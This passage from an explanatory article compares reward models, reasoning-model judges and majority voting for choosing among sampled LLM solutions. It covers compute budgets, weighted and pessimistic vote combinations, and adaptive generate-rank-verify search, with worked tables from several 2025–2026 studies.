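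Much of that 76-fold difference comes from Heimdall having about 21 times as many parameters as the ORM. A scalar model as large as Heimdall would use roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to process the same text, almost half as many as sampling uses.

The ORM reads only the final solution, not the long chain of thought that the generator writes first. When Montgomery and colleagues included the chain of thought, every selection method they tried with the ORM became less accurate.

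### Combining scores with votes

The ORM uses little compute, but its selections were worse than the vote's, so Montgomery and colleagues combined the two signals in two ways.

One is the weighted vote that Khalifa and colleagues used with ThinkPRM, in which the answer with the highest total wins:

total for answer a = sum of the scores of the responses that reach a

The other is pessimistic verification, which Shi and Jin introduced with Heimdall. It starts from the average score and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rarer answers:

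value of answer a = (average score of the responses that reach a) − α × ln N / (n + 1)

n is the number of responses that reach the answer, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When α = 0, the choice depends only on the average score. When α is very large, the penalty outweighs the score and the method becomes a majority vote.

Suppose a generator writes 32 solutions to the jacket problem, whose answer is €75, and an ORM scores each one between 0 and 1. The last column uses α = 0.5.

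| Answer | Responses | Average score | Total score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €80 | 18 | 0.40 | 7.20 | 0.31 |
| €75 | 13 | 0.70 | **9.10** | **0.58** |
| €90 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The majority vote returns €80. Best-of-32 returns €90 if no other solution scores above 0.95. Both combined methods return €75 because many responses give that answer and score well. Under these methods, one overrated solution can't win by itself.

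When a judge evaluates each response M times, the penalty becomes α × ln(NM) / (nM + 1), which shrinks as M grows. A more accurate evaluator needs less support from the vote, so α can be smaller. Shi and Jin used α = 0.1 with Heimdall, and Montgomery and colleagues used 0.5 with their ORM.

These are the accuracies, in percent, with 32 responses per problem:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
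|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 with the ORM | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Both combined methods beat the plain vote on all four tests, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. A lead of 2.5 points on AIME 2025 is less than one of its 30 problems, but the gain is more credible because it appears on every test. It also held on GPQA's science questions, although the ORM was trained only on maths. The gain justifies 2% more computation, but only for tasks with answers that a program can match and count.

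### The budget above which the judge wins

Montgomery and colleagues combined both the ORM's and Heimdall's scores with the vote, so their comparison at equal compute is fair in that respect. Heimdall worked best with two evaluations per solution. The ORM was more accurate below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per problem, and Heimdall was more accurate above that. With one evaluation per solution, Heimdall remained less accurate than the ORM, even with 128 solutions.

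By the figures in the table above, 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs are enough for about 34 solutions scored by the ORM, or about nine solutions that Heimdall judges twice. At the crossing point, Heimdall therefore does as well with nine candidates as the ORM and the vote do with 34. Heimdall is a much better evaluator, but it uses so much more compute per candidate that the two approaches perform equally well at this budget.

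The judge caught up with the ORM at 22.5 minutes per problem. The paper's headline figure, a 15.3-point lead for the ORM over the judge, is for a budget of 13.8 minutes. According to the published timings, that is how long it takes to write one solution and judge it twice, so the judge had only one solution to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, enough for about four judged solutions, the ORM led by only 2.8 points.

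With a much larger budget, a judge can reach an accuracy that a majority vote can't. Shi and Jin sampled 256 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem from the same generator, and Heimdall judged each solution 64 times, for a total of 16,384 evaluations per problem. Accuracy reached 83.3%, four problems more than the majority vote, which levelled off at 70%. The oracle scored 93.3%. Four of the problems had only one correct solution among the 256, and Heimdall selected it on one of them. The other three required spatial reasoning, which Shi and Jin describe as a weakness of Heimdall's base model.

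### Eight judged responses against 64 scored ones

*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators* seems to support the opposite conclusion. Kim and colleagues had three generators write 64 responses to each of 4,680 problems in maths, science and programming. Reasoning models, prompted as judges, chose among eight of the responses, while ORMs and PRMs chose among all 64. The judges outperformed the reward models by 4.3 to 6.6 points, using what Kim and colleagues count as a similar compute budget.

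The judges also won when every evaluator chose among the same number of responses. These are average accuracies with eight:

| Evaluator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (a single response) | 38.2% |
| Skywork-Reward 27B (ORM) | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 48.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B, judging whole responses | 48.7% |
| R1-Distill-32B, judging step by step | 50.3% |
| R1-Distill-32B, judging whole responses | 51.1% |
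| R1-Distill-32B, average of both scores | 52.0% |

Splitting responses into steps at line breaks caused some of the PRMs' deficit. When a language model inserted the step boundaries instead, the 72-billion-parameter PRM's score rose to 49.9%, about one percentage point below that of the 32-billion-parameter judge that evaluated whole responses.

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

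| | Montgomery and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar evaluators | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 to 72 billion parameters |
| Judge | 32 billion parameters, trained to judge | 7 or 32 billion parameters, prompted |
| Generator | Reasoning model, as large as the judge | Three models without long reasoning |
| Tasks in the cost comparison | AIME 2025 | Seven sets, including science and code |
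| Scores combined with a vote? | Yes | No |
| Measure of compute | Detailed FLOPs, and time | Parameters × tokens |

The vote explains much of the difference between the two results. Montgomery and colleagues' ORM also chose badly by itself and beat the judge only when combined with the vote. Kim and colleagues used scalar scores without a vote and didn't include majority voting as a baseline, so their result doesn't contradict Montgomery and colleagues' result.

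The size of the scalar evaluators matters just as much. Take the token counts from Kim and colleagues' own worked example, 1,000 for a response and 3,000 for an evaluation, and a 7-billion-parameter generator. In parameters × tokens:

- Sampling eight responses and judging each with a 32-billion-parameter model costs 8.2 × 10¹⁴.
- Sampling 64 responses and scoring them with a 72-billion-parameter PRM costs 5.1 × 10¹⁵, about six times as much.
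- Sampling 64 responses and scoring them with a 1.5-billion-parameter ORM costs 5.4 × 10¹⁴, less than the judge.

Judging eight responses can therefore take more or less compute than scoring 64, depending on which scalar model the judge replaces. The compute measure also counts tokens read and tokens written equally, so it understates how long a user waits for a judge.

The judges in Kim and colleagues' study were also far better at solving the problems than the generators were. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.0% of the problems with one response and 16.7% when R1-Distill-7B chose among eight. R1-Distill-7B alone solved 50.0% with one response. Its responses are longer, but one of them probably takes less compute than eight Qwen2.5-7B responses and eight rounds of judging. A user with access to such a judge would do better to use it as the generator. When R1-Distill-7B judged eight of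 its own responses, its accuracy rose to between 66.7% and 73.3%, depending on how much of each response it read. This is a gain of five to seven problems, but again there is no majority-vote result for comparison.

### More solutions or more evaluations

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, removed the difference in size by using the same model, or a fine-tuned version of it, as generator and judge. They count the cost of S solutions with V evaluations each as

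C = S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of an evaluation relative to a solution. They set λ to 2 for judges they trained and 1 for prompted ones. With 32 evaluations from a trained judge, one solution costs as much as 65 solutions without a judge. Earlier studies had compared judges and votes at the same number of solutions, which hides this cost.

The table shows how much more compute the judge needed than the vote, both to match the vote and to reach the gain in the last column.

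| Model and task | To match the vote | To beat it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | Nearly double |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, GPQA | – | 256 times | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

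Voting was the better use of a small compute budget in every case. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, it stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and using compute for judging became worthwhile only after that. The gains in the table are less certain than the compute figures because Singhi and colleagues used 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA. Each of the two gains with Llama-3.3-70B amounts to about two problems.

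Judging helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, choosing answers with the trained Llama judge solved up to 30% more problems than voting did. The trained version of Llama-3.1-8B needed as little as a sixteenth of the prompted version's compute for the same result, because each of its evaluations was more reliable. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current judges probably break even at smaller budgets than the table suggests.

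Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between generating solutions and evaluating them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of evaluations per solution to C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a user should therefore sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many evaluations of each. The other two models they tested favoured extra solutions even more. Shi and Jin reached the same conclusion with Heimdall. They explain that correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so a user has to sample many before a judge can find one.

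Listwise selection changes this calculation because one call covers many solutions. Toshniwal and colleagues ran 16 rounds of selection among 16 solutions. This took only one call per solution on average and beat a vote among 32 solutions.

### Checking only the leaders

A user can combine a scalar model, which takes little compute, with a better but more compute-intensive judge. The scalar model ranks all the responses, and the judge then checks only the top few. With Montgomery and colleagues' figures, sampling 32 solutions, scoring them with the ORM and having Heimdall judge the top four twice would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, a third of the compute needed to judge all 32 twice. If only one solution is correct, though, the ORM may leave it out of the top four.

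Kim and colleagues tested a version with a judge in both stages. R1-Distill-32B first judged whole responses, then checked step by step only those that scored above 0.99. This was almost as accurate as applying both methods to every response, but the paper doesn't report how much compute it saved. In *CoBa* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge evaluates all 16 responses. A program then uses those scores and how often each answer occurs to pick the leaders for a 14-billion-parameter judge to evaluate.

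A program can also use score thresholds, rather than ranking, to decide which responses get a second check that takes more time or compute. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy uses two thresholds on the first check's score. The program accepts responses above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to the second check, which a person may do. In the paper's experiments on maths and sequential decisions, this was about as reliable as giving every response the second check.

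Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, also let the program decide when to stop sampling. Their total cost is

cost = c₁ × (responses sampled and scored) + c₂ × (responses checked)

where c₁ is the price of writing and scoring one response and c₂ the price of one costly check. The search ends when a response passes. If the program knew how likely a response with each score was to pass, the cheapest policy would be to check a response exactly when that probability exceeds a threshold τ, which solves

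c₂ × (average of max(h − τ, 0)) = τ × c₁

Here h is the probability that a response passes, given its score, and the average is over the generator's responses. The expected total cost is then c₂/τ.

Suppose c₁ = 1, c₂ = 10, and one response in five gets a high score. High-scoring responses pass half the time, and the rest pass 2% of the time. The equation becomes 10 × 0.2 × (0.5 − τ) = τ, so τ = 1/3. The program should therefore check only the high-scoring responses, which takes 10/(1/3) = 30 units of compute on average. Checking every response would take about 95.

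In practice, these probabilities are unknown and differ from problem to problem. Dughmi and colleagues therefore propose a search that works in rounds. In each round, the program samples more responses, adds them to the unchecked ones from earlier rounds, and checks those with the highest scores. The compute budget grows each round, so easy problems use little compute and harder ones get more samples and checks. They prove that the expected compute is at most 154 times the lowest possible, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. In tests, the search did much better than this bound.

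The test of the adaptive search covered 27 maths competition problems and 83 programming problems, and each check took ten times as much compute as a sample. A fixed policy samples and checks the same number of responses for every problem. The fixed policy that solved all the problems with the least compute used 2.9 times as much as the adaptive search in maths and 5.5 times as much in programming. With the same average compute as the adaptive search, the best fixed policy succeeded in only 74.4% of the maths trials and 88.0% of the programming trials.

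These savings may not carry over to judges. Dughmi and colleagues used only problems with at least one correct sample and checked responses against the answer key or with hidden tests, so the search could safely stop at the first response that passed. A judge's acceptance is less reliable, especially after many rejections.
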